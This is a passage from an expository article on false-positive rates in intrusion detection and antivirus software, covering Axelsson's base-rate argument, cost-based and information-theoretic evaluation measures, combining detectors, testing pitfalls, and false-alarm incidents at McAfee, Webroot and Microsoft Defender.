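| Best system, hand-written signatures | 75% | under 2 | under 3 in 100,000 | over 81% | over 33% |
| Rules learned by data mining | 64% | 20 | 30 in 100,000 | 28% | 4% |
| Another system with hand-written rules | 45% | 46 | 70 in 100,000 | 11% | 1.3% |

Precision was much higher in the test because the organisers launched 12 attacks a day, or one for every 5,500 normal sessions. This base rate is about nine times the one at Axelsson's installation.

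Axelsson judged the best system to be close to his requirement, and the other two at least an order of magnitude worse. But he had several doubts about the data. US export restrictions kept him from examining it, so he could not check whether the simulated traffic resembled real traffic. If the ordinary traffic in a test is unrealistic, the measured false-positive rate will be unrealistic too. McHugh criticised this evaluation and its 1999 successor in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), complaining that the organisers had published relatively little about how they validated their test data.

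Axelsson also noticed that detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were not in the training data, without a matching rise in false alarms. He suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the ordinary traffic. A system with too narrow a model of normal traffic would then pass the test but raise false alarms as soon as its users did something new.

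At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of the familiar attacks, depending on the category, but fewer than 25% of the new ones in two of the four categories. All three systems in the table completely missed the four attacks that the organisers had invented for the evaluation. Sometimes a small change, such as slowing down a scan, hid an attack from a particular system.

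Axelsson expected the false alarm problem to get worse once intrusion detection systems went on sale. Attackers could then study the signatures and vary their methods to evade them, as virus writers did with polymorphic viruses. Designers can respond by making signatures more general, but they will then also match more harmless activity.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999), Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter tested four methods of detecting intrusions from a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data. Most of their data on normal use came from production computers.

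Their simplest method lists every sequence of six consecutive calls in the training data. When the program runs later, the detector counts any sequence missing from the list as a mismatch and raises an alarm if enough of the last 20 sequences are mismatches. A variant also counts very rare sequences as mismatches. Of the other two methods, one uses RIPPER, a program that learns rules for predicting the next call, and the other uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how calls follow one another.

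With suitable thresholds, each method caught over 95% of the intrusions on average. Axelsson found that one of RIPPER's results almost met his requirement and that the hidden Markov model came close.

However, Warrender and colleagues counted false positives per call or per sequence of calls, and these are much smaller units than Axelsson's events. Their data from MIT's printing program covers two weeks and contains 2.9 million calls, or about 200,000 a day. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per call would therefore mean about two false alarms a day from printing alone, twice what Axelsson allowed for his whole site. A detector can match his number without meeting his requirement. (Axelsson admitted that he had "somewhat skirted" the question of units.)

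Warrender and colleagues were cautious about their results too. They had data on only a few programs and no estimate of the error in their false-positive rates. Those rates differed more between programs than between methods, so a detector's rate on one program is weak evidence of its rate on another. Sendmail, a large mail program with varied behavior, was among the hardest to model.

The oldest results Axelsson cited came from *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse* (1993), in which Helman and Liepins reported on two anomaly detectors. One was an earlier tool called Wisdom and Sense, and the other was a statistical detector that they claimed was close to optimal. Both had false-positive rates at least ten times what Axelsson considered acceptable.

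Helman and Liepins, who treated legitimate use and misuse as two random processes that generate transactions, also proved that the difference between these processes limits the accuracy of any detector. If intruders do much the same things as legitimate users, no detector can reliably tell them apart, just as a virus scanner has trouble telling a disk-repair tool from a virus. The base rate sets a ceiling on false positives, and the overlap between the two kinds of activity determines how many attacks a detector can catch while staying below that ceiling.

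Axelsson concluded from these results that anomaly detection might have a long way to go, with false-positive rates several orders of magnitude too high. Signature detection, he concluded, seemed to come close to the requirement. The evidence doesn't support this contrast. He counted only the two detectors of Helman and Liepins as anomaly detection and wrote that RIPPER was not an anomaly system "per se". But Warrender and colleagues trained all their models on normal behaviour and wrote that other researchers had adapted RIPPER to anomaly detection. Two of the three detectors near his requirement were therefore anomaly detectors. Two of the DARPA systems that looked for known attacks were also far from meeting it.

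He also described all the DARPA entrants as signature-based, although one was an anomaly detector that used neural networks. According to Lippmann and colleagues, this detector caught all 22 attacks in which a user took control of a particular machine, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day.

Regardless of how the detectors are classified, Axelsson found that several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times his limit, and some of these caught less than 70% of attacks. He estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of the alarms from such a detector would be real.

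### Arithmetic and assumptions

The base rate, the detection rate and the desired precision determine the highest acceptable false-positive rate. For 2 intrusions per 100,000 events, a detection rate of 0.7 and a precision of 50%, it is 1.4 in 100,000. Axelsson's figure of 1 in 100,000 is a round number slightly below that.

The result is sensitive to the inputs, which are assumptions. The next table shows how it changes with the number of intrusions and the precision the officer requires, with the detection rate fixed at 0.7.

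| Intrusions a day, among 100,000 events | Highest f for 50% precision | Highest f for 10% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 in 100,000 | 13 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 14 in 100,000 | 126 in 100,000 |

If there were ten times as many intrusions and the officer tolerated nine false alarms for each real one, the limit would be 90 times as high. All three DARPA systems in the earlier table would then be precise enough, if they performed in the field as they did in the test. But at that limit the officer would have to handle more than 100 false alarms a day, so workload could become the tighter constraint.

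Axelsson did not expect the base rate to rise. Faster computers would produce more audit records, and he doubted that intrusions would increase as quickly. He thought intrusions would make a difference only at a level of "say 30% or more", by which time the site would have a serious problem anyway. But by his own formula, a detector with a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 reaches 50% precision when only 0.14% of events are intrusions, or 143 intrusions a day. That is about 70 times the number he assumed, so his forecast doesn't depend on the 30% figure.

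Axelsson thought his scenario best suited to quick attacks, often over a network, where the detector has no chance to observe the intruder beforehand. Somebody who uses a stolen account for days leaves traces in far more than ten records, which raises the base rate. He also treated all intrusions as one kind, although some are much easier to detect than others.

Axelsson's main conclusion was that an intrusion detection system's performance depends less on its ability to recognise intrusions than on "its ability to suppress false alarms". He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions the system is expected to detect. Even a rate of one false alarm in 100,000 events would produce half as many false alarms as there are intrusions in a day.

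Lippmann and colleagues were more worried about missed attacks. Their best system had very few false alarms and failed mainly on attacks that were new to it, so they urged researchers to concentrate on detecting new attacks while keeping false alarms low. The two views are compatible, because loosening the rules to catch new attacks usually produces more false alarms. The evaluation couldn't show how many more there would be in ordinary traffic that differed from the training data.

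Axelsson became less pessimistic between the two versions. In 1999 he doubted that even signature detection could reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching 50% to 70% of intrusions. In 2000 he wrote that existing signature systems seemed to come close in tests, but that nobody yet knew whether they would come as close in the field. He added that proving intrusion detection could not meet the standard would take as much work as proving that it could.

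## How intrusion detection researchers answered Axelsson

Axelsson's limit of one false alarm in 100,000 events depends on his belief that a security officer needs about half of the alarms to be real. Later researchers kept his arithmetic but disagreed about that standard, how to measure a detector, and what to count.

### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth checking if a missed attack would do enough damage. In 2001 Gaffney and Ulvila turned this idea into a method for choosing a detector's threshold. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) extended the method to pairs of detectors and argued against judging a detector by its false-alarm rate alone, or by the area under its ROC curve.

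The method assigns a cost, C_FA, to each false alarm and a cost, C_miss, to each missed attack. C_FA covers the responder's time and any disruption to users during the investigation. C_miss covers the damage the intruder does before someone notices, plus the repairs.

Suppose the detector has some evidence about an item, such as a score. The likelihood ratio L is the probability of seeing that evidence if the item is malicious, divided by the probability of seeing it if the item is benign. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the item is malicious are L · π/(1−π). Raising an alarm wastes C_FA if the item is benign, and staying silent loses C_miss if it is malicious. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

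C_miss · P(malicious | evidence) > C_FA · P(benign | evidence),

which means that the odds must exceed C_FA/C_miss. Substituting the odds gives the rule: raise an alarm when

L > (C_FA / C_miss) · (1−π)/π.

At Axelsson's imaginary site, the last factor is 49,999. If both errors cost the same, L must exceed that number, but if a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, an L of 50 is enough.

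The rule also gives the lowest probability of an intrusion at which an alarm is worth answering. If a miss is C times as bad as a false alarm, that probability is 1/(1+C). Axelsson's 50% is the case where C is 1.

Take a detector at his site that catches 70% of intrusions and flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events. It raises 1.4 real alarms and 100 false ones a day, a precision of 1.4%. An alarm from it has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.001, or 700. Whether that is good enough depends on the costs, which are invented here:

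- A missed intrusion costs $2,000, and checking a false alarm takes $5 of the officer's time. The likelihood ratio has to exceed 49,999/400, or 125, and it does. The alarms prevent $2,800 of damage a day and cost $500 to check.
- A missed intrusion still costs $2,000, but the system responds to every alarm by disconnecting the machine, which costs $100 in lost work when the alarm is false. The likelihood ratio now has to exceed 2,500, and it doesn't. The site loses $10,000 a day to prevent $2,800 of damage.

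The same precision can be high enough to justify alerting a person but too low to justify shutting down a system automatically.

Axelsson's worry about the officer still applies, because the rule identifies which alarms are worth answering but can't predict whether a bored person will answer them. At five minutes each, 100 false alarms take more than eight hours, and the calculation assumes that she gives the last one as much attention as the first. If she has time for only a random tenth of the alarms, the detector still prevents $280 of damage for $50 of work, but it prevents none if she stops looking altogether.

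### The DARPA evaluation with costs

Ulvila and Gaffney applied the method to a detector similar to one that a Columbia team entered in the 1998 DARPA evaluation. They took the base rate to be 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions, or 6.5 in 100,000. They describe this as one day's traffic, but by the organisers' figures it was ten days'. They assumed that a missed intrusion is as bad as 500 false alarms.

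For each of the detector's five settings, the table gives the precision and the expected cost over 100,000 sessions. The expected cost per session is f(1−π) + Cπ(1−t), where one false alarm costs 1 unit. The last column gives the expected cost at a site where a miss costs only five times as much as a false alarm.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision | Cost if C = 500 | Cost if C = 5 |
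|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | 60% | 66% | 1,305 | 15 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 66% | 46% | 1,113 | 16 |
| 7 in 100,000 | 68% | 39% | 1,049 | 17 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 70% | 31% | 987 | 20 |
| 15 in 100,000 | 72% | 24% | 927 | 24 |
| No detector | 0% | n/a | 3,258 | 33 |

Only the first setting meets Axelsson's standard of 50% precision. With a cost ratio of 500, it costs about 40% more than the most sensitive setting, where three in four alarms are false. With a ratio of 5, it is the cheapest setting.

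At a ratio of 500, Ulvila and Gaffney found it worth responding to this detector's alarms when the base rate is between about 1 in 15 million sessions and 0.71%. Below that range, the cheapest policy is to ignore the alarms. Above it, the detector misses so many costly attacks that it would be cheaper to treat every session as an intrusion.

The weak point is the cost ratio. Ulvila and Gaffney conceded that companies were reluctant to share information about their costs. They suggested that an organisation work through the steps it would take to answer an alarm, and use industry surveys and its own records to estimate the damage from an attack. A rough estimate of the ratio may be enough. For the detector in the table, the most sensitive setting is cheapest at any ratio above about 38, so an operator would choose it whether the ratio was 200 or 2,000. The least sensitive setting is cheapest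 at any ratio between about 0.5 and 8.

### Measuring capability without costs

Gu, Fogla and colleagues objected in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (2006) that people set these cost ratios subjectively because they lack good models of risk. They also doubted that the ratio stays constant, since another false alarm matters more to a team that already has too many. They wanted a measure that depends only on the base rate and the detector's two error rates.

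Their measure comes from information theory. Entropy expresses uncertainty in bits, and the outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For a single item that is malicious with probability π, the entropy is

H(π) = −π log₂ π − (1−π) log₂(1−π).

Once the detector has given its verdict, some uncertainty remains. Let p be the detector's precision and q the probability that an unflagged item is malicious. The average remaining uncertainty is P(alarm) · H(p) + P(no alarm) · H(q). The intrusion detection capability is the share of the original uncertainty that the detector removes:

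C_ID = [H(π) − remaining uncertainty] / H(π).

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector whose alarms are unrelated to attacks scores 0.

Gu and colleagues compare two detectors at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The table adds the steps of the calculation for a million items, ten of which are malicious.

| | Sensitive detector | Quiet detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |
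| Attacks caught | 9.9 | 7 |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.49% | 0.70% |
| Uncertainty before | 180.5 bits | 180.5 bits |
| Uncertainty after | 92.6 bits | 119.6 bits |
| Capability | 0.487 | 0.337 |

The quiet detector has higher precision, but the sensitive one has higher capability. Gu and colleagues took such cases as evidence that capability, their measure, is more informative, because the quiet detector misses three in ten attacks and this barely lowers its precision.

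Their conclusion about the relative importance of the two error rates was close to Axelsson's. A detector with a 10% false-positive rate that misses 10% of attacks has a capability of 0.14 at the same base rate. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% raises that to 0.31, while cutting the share of missed attacks to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

The measure relies on value judgements more than it appears to. In the table, choosing the sensitive detector means accepting 1,000 more false alarms to catch 2.9 more attacks, or about 345 false alarms for each extra attack caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does, the question Gu and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

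In *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, also from 2006, Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon made this point mathematically by proving that maximising the capability is the same as minimising an expected cost, with the costs set by a formula instead of by the operator. For the Columbia detector at the DARPA base rate, the formula gives costs of 15.5 for a missed attack, 2.8 for a detected attack, 0.22 for a false alarm and almost nothing for a harmless session that the detector passes. Missing an attack instead of detecting it therefore adds 12.7 to the cost, about 59 times the 0.22 that a false alarm adds. An operator who sets the threshold by capability accepts that ratio, whether or not it suits the site.

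Gu and colleagues also complained that, under the cost method, a badly chosen ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm makes the detector's error rates irrelevant. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and a detection rate of 90%, the expected cost is the same as with no detector at all for any ratio below about 111. But this seems to be the right answer. If a miss costs only as much as 50 false alarms, a detector that raises 111 false alarms for every attack it catches isn't worth using. Cárdenas and colleagues likewise conclude from such a result that the organisation should not use that detector in that environment, and should either hire more people to handle alarms or look for a better product.

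An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows how far the standards can diverge. They recorded about six hours of web traffic on a university's network, removed the known attacks and inserted their own. About 1 packet in 100,000 belonged to an attack. They then ran PAYL, which learns the usual byte frequencies in network packets and flags unusual packets, and Snort, which matches packets against attack signatures.

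At the threshold that gave it the highest capability, PAYL caught 10.6% of the attack packets and wrongly flagged 0.07% of the others. Snort caught only 1.2%, partly because the attack tool was designed to evade it, but wrongly flagged fewer than one packet in a million. Gu and colleagues judged PAYL better because its capability was 0.033 and Snort's was 0.008. By precision, Snort was better, with about 15% to PAYL's 0.15%, because PAYL found nine times as many attack packets but raised a thousand times as many false alarms.

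### Plotting detection against precision

Cárdenas and colleagues preferred to show the operator a graph and let her choose the setting. An ROC curve is hard to read when attacks are rare, because all the useful settings are squeezed against its left edge. Few people could tell from the curve whether a false-positive rate of 0.1% is much better than one of 0.5%.

Their alternative, the intrusion detector operating characteristic (IDOC), plots the detection rate against precision. Since precision depends on the base rate, the graph has a separate curve for each base rate the operator thinks plausible. A detector that guesses at random appears as a vertical line where precision equals the base rate, because the items it flags are no more likely than any others to be intrusions.

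To see how a point moves, take the Columbia detector at the setting with the highest capability. It catches 67.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.0276%. On an ROC graph this is one point. On an IDOC graph it becomes a row of points at the same height:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% |

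An operator who doesn't know the base rate can still see how much it affects the share of alarms that are false. If she believes the base rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, she can expect between one in three and four in five alarms to be false.

Other fields use a very similar graph, the precision-recall curve, which plots the same two quantities for one base rate. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, drew a ROC curve and a precision-recall curve from the same artificial scores, with one malicious item for every 100 benign ones. The ROC curve looked excellent, but the precision-recall curve showed that the detector was too imprecise for many security uses. Malicious items are much rarer at Axelsson's site, so the two curves would differ far more there.

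### Attackers can change the rates

All of these methods take the base rate and the two error rates as given. Cárdenas and colleagues pointed out that an attacker has some control over all three. He can attack more or less often, design attacks that the detector misses, and send harmless packets that match a signature so that the operator sees more false alarms.

They therefore proposed judging a detector by its worst case within stated limits. If an attacker can evade detection with extra probability b and make a benign item trigger an alarm with probability a, the detection rate falls from t to t(1−b) and the false-positive rate rises from f to a + f(1−a). The organisation then chooses the detector and setting whose worst case is least bad.

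Suppose an attacker evades the Columbia detector in 20% of the attacks it would otherwise catch, uses decoys to trigger alarms on 0.1% of harmless sessions, and attacks half as often as expected. The detection rate drops from 67% to 54%. Precision drops from 14% at the DARPA base rate to 1.4%, mostly because of the decoys, so an attacker can deliberately make a false-positive rate that was tolerable in a test intolerable.

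The worst-case base rate depends on whether the operator wants to keep precision high or expected cost low. Precision is lowest when attacks are rarer than expected, because nearly all the alarms are then false. Expected cost is usually highest when attacks are more frequent than expected, because more attacks get through. An operator therefore can't prepare for both by assuming a single pessimistic base rate.

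### Counting records, events or packets

McHugh had complained in 2000 that the DARPA evaluation lacked a proper unit of analysis. The new measures had the same problem, because the number of false alarms and the number of attacks both depend on what one counts as an item.

Axelsson's imaginary day has 1,000,000 records, of which 20 belong to two intrusions. Suppose a detector classifies each record separately, flagging seven of the ten records from each intrusion and wrongly flagging 100 harmless records. The records can also be grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, with an event counted as flagged if any of its records is flagged. The detector then wrongly flags 100 events if the 100 harmless records all fall in different events, but ten if they fill ten events completely.

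| Unit | Real alarms | False alarms | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 14 | 100 | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 12% |
| Event, false alarms scattered | 2 | 100 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Event, false alarms bunched | 2 | 10 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 17% |

In every row, the base rate is 2 in 100,000 and the detector has flagged the same number of records. Yet its precision ranges from 2% to 17%, and it catches either 70% or all of the malicious items. A vendor could quote whichever row looks best. Counting by the day would make the detector look even better, because an intruder attempts an attack at Axelsson's site every day, so a useless alarm that means only "somebody attacked today" is always right.

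The most useful unit to count is probably whatever a person has to open and decide about. If the officer's screen shows one entry per event, she has either 12 or 102 entries to look at, and the number of flagged records behind them matters little to her. Grouping related alarms into one entry can therefore reduce her work without changing the detector, provided the false alarms come in bunches. But an entry with 40 harmless records and one malicious record can look harmless.

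Gu and colleagues ran into this problem with network detectors. Snort and PAYL classify single packets, whereas Bro classifies flows (the packets that make up one connection). One can convert packet results to flow results by calling a flow malicious if it contains any malicious packet, but one must then convert the error rates too. If a detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless packets, and its errors are independent, a harmless flow of 50 packets has about a 0.5% chance of setting off an alarm, about 50 times the rate per packet.

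Network packets and a program's requests to its operating system have no common measure, so comparing a network detector with one that watches programs requires a judgement about what the two have in common. Gu and colleagues recommended comparing detectors only on the same unit and the same data. They didn't think the unit mattered when tuning a single detector, but the table suggests that it can. If lowering the threshold adds false alarms that mostly repeat existing ones, the increase looks large when counted per record but small when counted per event.

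### Combining two tests

Doctors often follow a positive screening test with a different test. This works because, in the odds form of Bayes' theorem, each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by that test's likelihood ratio, provided the tests make their errors independently.

At Axelsson's site, an alarm from a detector as accurate as the 99% medical test raises the odds of an intrusion from 1:49,999 to about 1:505. If a second, independent detector with the same rates also gives an alarm, the odds rise to about 1:5, a probability of 16%. Requiring a third such detector to agree would bring the probability to 95% and still catch 97% of intrusions, which Axelsson doubted a single detector could do.

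The second detector also needs to look only at what the first one flags. If the first flags 1% of events, the site can afford a second that takes 100 times as long per event for the same total effort. (Some safety classifiers for language models now work in two such stages.)

As with IBM's voting networks, the gain shrinks when detectors make the same mistakes. Both may flag a system administrator who works at night and changes many files, because her activity is unusual. The gain gets smaller as the second detector repeats more of the first one's false alarms. The next table assumes that each detector catches 99% of intrusions and that their misses are independent.

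| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | Factor by which both alarms together raise the odds | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 9,801 | 16% |
| 10% | 980 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 196 | 0.39% |
| 100% | 98 | 0.20% |

Even if the second detector repeats only a tenth of the first one's errors, nine-tenths of the gain in the odds is lost. If it repeats all of them, it doesn't improve the odds and slightly reduces the detection rate. The second detector's accuracy on ordinary events is a poor guide to its value, so an operator needs to test it on the events the first one misclassified.

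### Using a second detector to catch more

Requiring two alarms reduces false positives. One can also respond when either detector raises an alarm, which catches more attacks. Ulvila and Gaffney worked out the rates for both policies, assuming independence. If both detectors must agree, the combined rates are

t = t₁t₂ and f = f₁f₂.

If either is enough, they are

t = 1 − (1−t₁)(1−t₂) and f = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂.

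They applied this to the Columbia-like detector and a weaker one, again with a cost ratio of 500 and the DARPA base rate. The table uses the lowest-cost settings for each policy. Costs are per 100,000 sessions, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

| Respond when | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better detector raises an alarm | 15 in 100,000 | 72% | 24% | 927 |
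| Both do | 0.015 in 100,000 | 37% | 99% | 2,038 |
| Either does | 75 in 100,000 | 86% | 7% | 531 |

Requiring both detectors to agree makes the alarms believable but misses nearly two-thirds of the attacks. At these costs, responding to either detector has the lowest expected cost, although 93% of the alarms are then false. Adding the weaker detector cuts the expected cost by more than 40%, even though it is worse than the other at every setting.

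Ulvila and Gaffney found that the best way to use the two detectors depends on the base rate. When fewer than about 1 session in 6 million is an intrusion, responding only when both detectors agree has the lowest expected cost. Between that rate and about 1 in 270,000, it is best to follow the better detector alone, and above that, it is best to respond when either raises an alarm. So when attacks are extremely rare, suppressing false alarms is still the priority, as Axelsson argued, even at a cost ratio of 500.

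They also considered pairing the better detector with one that never raises a false alarm. Wagner and Dean had described a method of analysing a program's code in advance that they claimed eliminates false alarms. False positives would not limit such a detector, because its alarms would always be right, however rare attacks were. Nobody had measured how many attacks it would catch, so Ulvila and Gaffney assumed 30%. The pair would then catch 80% of attacks, up from 72% for the better detector alone, with no additional false alarms, and would cut the cost by about a third. Antivirus vendors did something similar when they kept their signatures and added heuristics for everything else.

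### Error rates from tests

Every method so far starts from measured error rates, and Ulvila and Gaffney explicitly did not address how to obtain them. When attacks are rare, small mistakes in measuring these rates can greatly distort the result.

Gu and colleagues compared two DARPA entrants on 17 probing attacks, in which an intruder explores a network for weaknesses. One entrant detected 88% of the attacks with one false alarm in 660,000 sessions, and the other detected 97% with seven. Their capabilities are 0.839 and 0.888, but the data are too sparse to support three decimal places. The difference in detection amounts to one or two attacks, and a detector that averages four false alarms per test would raise one or none about 9% of the time.

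To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets Axelsson's limit, researchers have to run it on about 300,000 harmless events without a single false alarm. They also have to know that the events are harmless. If one label in 10,000 is wrong, a day's data from Axelsson's site would contain about ten mislabelled events and only two intrusions.

Arp and colleagues examined how well researchers handled such problems. They checked 30 papers for ten common pitfalls. All the papers used machine learning and had appeared at the leading security conferences in the previous ten years. They also asked the papers' authors for their views. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls.

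One pitfall is the choice of measures that hide a low precision when attacks are rare. Several others make the error rates themselves look better than they are:

- The data may not represent real conditions. Android malware researchers have few public collections to draw on, so they often combine files from different sources or use synthetic ones.
- The labels may be wrong. Many researchers label files with VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of antivirus scanners, and its results are not always consistent.
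- The detector may learn something irrelevant that happens to distinguish the two groups. If most attacks in a test come from one part of the internet, it can score well by recognising the addresses. Arp and colleagues found this kind of problem in 20% of the papers.
- The researchers may train on information from the future, by mixing old and new samples, although a real detector has to face attacks that appear after its training.
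- They may choose the threshold on the test data, which makes the reported rates the best that anyone could have picked with hindsight.

The last of these bears directly on the false-positive ceiling. A researcher can use an ROC curve to find the threshold that gives one false alarm in 100,000 events, but Arp and colleagues warn that real traffic varies so much that the same threshold may behave quite differently elsewhere. They recommend setting thresholds on separate validation data, which prevents researchers from choosing them with hindsight. That data may still differ from traffic on the network where the detector is installed, so the operator has to monitor false alarms there and adjust the threshold again.

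## What false alarms cost antivirus vendors after 2000, and how they reduced them

Antivirus products usually respond to alarms automatically, whereas the operator of an intrusion detection system decides how to respond to each one and can adjust the system when false alarms mount up. An antivirus product deletes a suspicious file or quarantines it so that it can't run, and does this on every machine that has the file and the latest update. A false alarm can therefore do damage before anyone reads it.

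### Why automatic removal needs a lower limit

In G DATA's *The real reason why malware detection is hard—and underestimated* (2022), malware analyst Karsten Hahn disputes the belief that a 5% false-positive rate is good. The Windows folder on a Windows 10 machine holds roughly 500,000 files, so such a detector would wrongly flag about 25,000 of them. Hahn asks whether readers would bet on the system still working after losing that many.

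Calculating precision also requires a detection rate and the number of malicious files. In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 98% of malicious files and scans a machine with 200,000 clean files and two malicious ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it removes an average of 1.96 malicious files and 10,000 clean ones, so about one removal in 5,100 is correct. The table shows the results at lower false-positive rates if the detection rate stays at 98%.

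| False-positive rate | Clean files removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 49% |
| 0.00001% | 0.02 | 99% |

The third row is Axelsson's limit for intrusion detection, at which about half of a security officer's alarms would be real. An antivirus product with the same rate would remove almost one clean file for every malicious one. Hahn cites Axelsson's figure and argues that antivirus products have to do better. The cost rule that Gaffney and Ulvila applied to intrusion detection supports the same conclusion. If removing a clean file does ten times as much harm as leaving a malicious one, removal is worthwhile only when the file is at least 91% likely to be malicious.

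These averages also don't show how unevenly the damage is spread, because a detector normally gives the same verdict on every copy of a file. A million such machines running a detector from the bottom row would lose 20,000 clean files between them, which sounds tolerable if each loss is a random file. But while an error on an obscure program may affect a dozen people, an error on a part of Windows can disable all million machines on the same morning.

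### McAfee's update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010, McAfee released virus definition update 5958, meant to detect a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, it also matched svchost.exe, a Windows system file. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that McAfee's scanner blocked and quarantined the file, which made the machine shut down and sometimes crash with a blue screen. According to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010), affected machines restarted repeatedly and lost their network connection.

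Losing the network made the repair much slower. Many companies distributed McAfee's updates through its central management tool, ePolicy Orchestrator. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* notes that this tool seemed to have spread the bad update faster but couldn't undo it, because it could no longer reach the machines. Someone had to go to each computer in person. At 20 minutes per machine, a company with 5,000 disabled computers would need about 1,700 hours of work.

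McAfee initially estimated that the fault had affected less than half of one percent of its consumers and business accounts. This estimate counted customers rather than machines, and one business account can cover thousands of computers. The Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet problems, received reports of networks with thousands of machines down and of organisations that had to close until they found a fix. An analyst visiting Intel's headquarters told AFP that the update "pretty much took Intel down today". Criminals set up websites that offered a repair but delivered malware.

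McAfee first said that the update had passed its quality tests. eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* also reports the company's claim that customers were safe if they had kept the default setting, which left running processes unscanned. By the next evening, McAfee was blaming a recent change to its test environment. A McAfee engineer later gave customers more detail, which one of them recorded in 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010). A colleague with about 15 years at the company had altered the test environment to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody had restored the standard one. The tests then failed to show that the new definition was too loose to tell the virus from the Windows file.

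The engineer described several changes:

- Each update would have to pass tests in the main laboratory, in a second laboratory and in McAfee's own IT department. Automatic controls would prevent anyone from leaving the test environment in an altered state.
- McAfee would keep a list of critical system files for its scanner to leave alone.
- Customers could send in a copy of their standard installation, programs written in-house included, and McAfee would test updates against it.
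- McAfee had found that it had no way to withdraw a bad update quickly or to alert customers. It planned better messages and an easier way for customers to return to an earlier update.

McAfee also offered to reimburse home users for reasonable repair costs and to extend their subscriptions by two years. Business customers got a year of automated security checks, which didn't cover what some small firms had already paid consultants to repair their computers.

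Virus Bulletin's *Serious false positive hits users of old McAfee engines* (2009) describes another McAfee update, nine months earlier, that flagged vital system files and crashed computers with an outdated version of the scanner, although the customer who wrote the account above thought such a failure had happened only once in about four years.

### Webroot and Microsoft Defender

Withdrawing a bad update quickly does not repair the computers it has already affected. Another vendor, Webroot, had a faulty rule in circulation for just 13 minutes. According to iTnews' *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware*, the rule classified Windows system files as a trojan, quarantined them and left users around the world with unusable computers. Webroot withdrew the rule, but customers still had to log in to a website and override the quarantine by hand.

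More recent errors in Microsoft Defender, the scanner that comes with Windows, did less harm. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) describes one that began around 26 November 2025. Defender flagged harmless activity in svchost.exe and PowerShell, a tool for running commands. Users got repeated notifications, and some webcams may have stopped working, but the university did not report any computers failing to start.

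On 30 April 2026, an update caused Microsoft Defender to flag two root certificates from DigiCert, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and software makers. When Windows trusts a root certificate, it also trusts the certificates issued under it. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender removed the certificates from some machines and that IT teams had to work out whether someone had broken in. Microsoft said it had corrected the alert logic, and a later update restored the certificates.

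Microsoft didn't explain the error. According to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026), security researchers suspected a connection with a theft at DigiCert a few weeks earlier. The thieves had obtained 60 certificates for signing software and used some of them to sign malware. If the researchers are right, Microsoft was trying to catch malware signed with the stolen certificates and also flagged DigiCert's two legitimate root certificates, which weren't involved in the theft.

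### How testers put a price on false alarms

Incidents like these are too rare for buyers to use them to compare products, so buyers rely on testing organisations instead. *Spotlight on security: The problem with false alarms*, from the Austrian testing institute AV-Comparatives, points out that a product can easily reach a high detection rate by blocking every program it doesn't recognise. The institute has therefore included a set of clean files in its public tests since August 2008.

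AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) measured how well products detected malware that their makers had never seen. The testers froze 20 products as they stood on 10 February 2010 and had them scan 27,271 malicious files that appeared between 11 and 18 February. No signature for those particular files could exist yet, so a product had to rely on heuristics or on a file's resemblance to older malware. The scan did not run the files, which put products that watch a program's behaviour at a disadvantage.

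The testers sorted the products into four groups by detection rate, then lowered the award of those with too many false alarms:

| False alarms | Lowest group | Third group | Second group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to few (up to 15) | Tested | Standard | Advanced | Advanced+ |
| Many (over 15) | Tested | Tested | Standard | Advanced |
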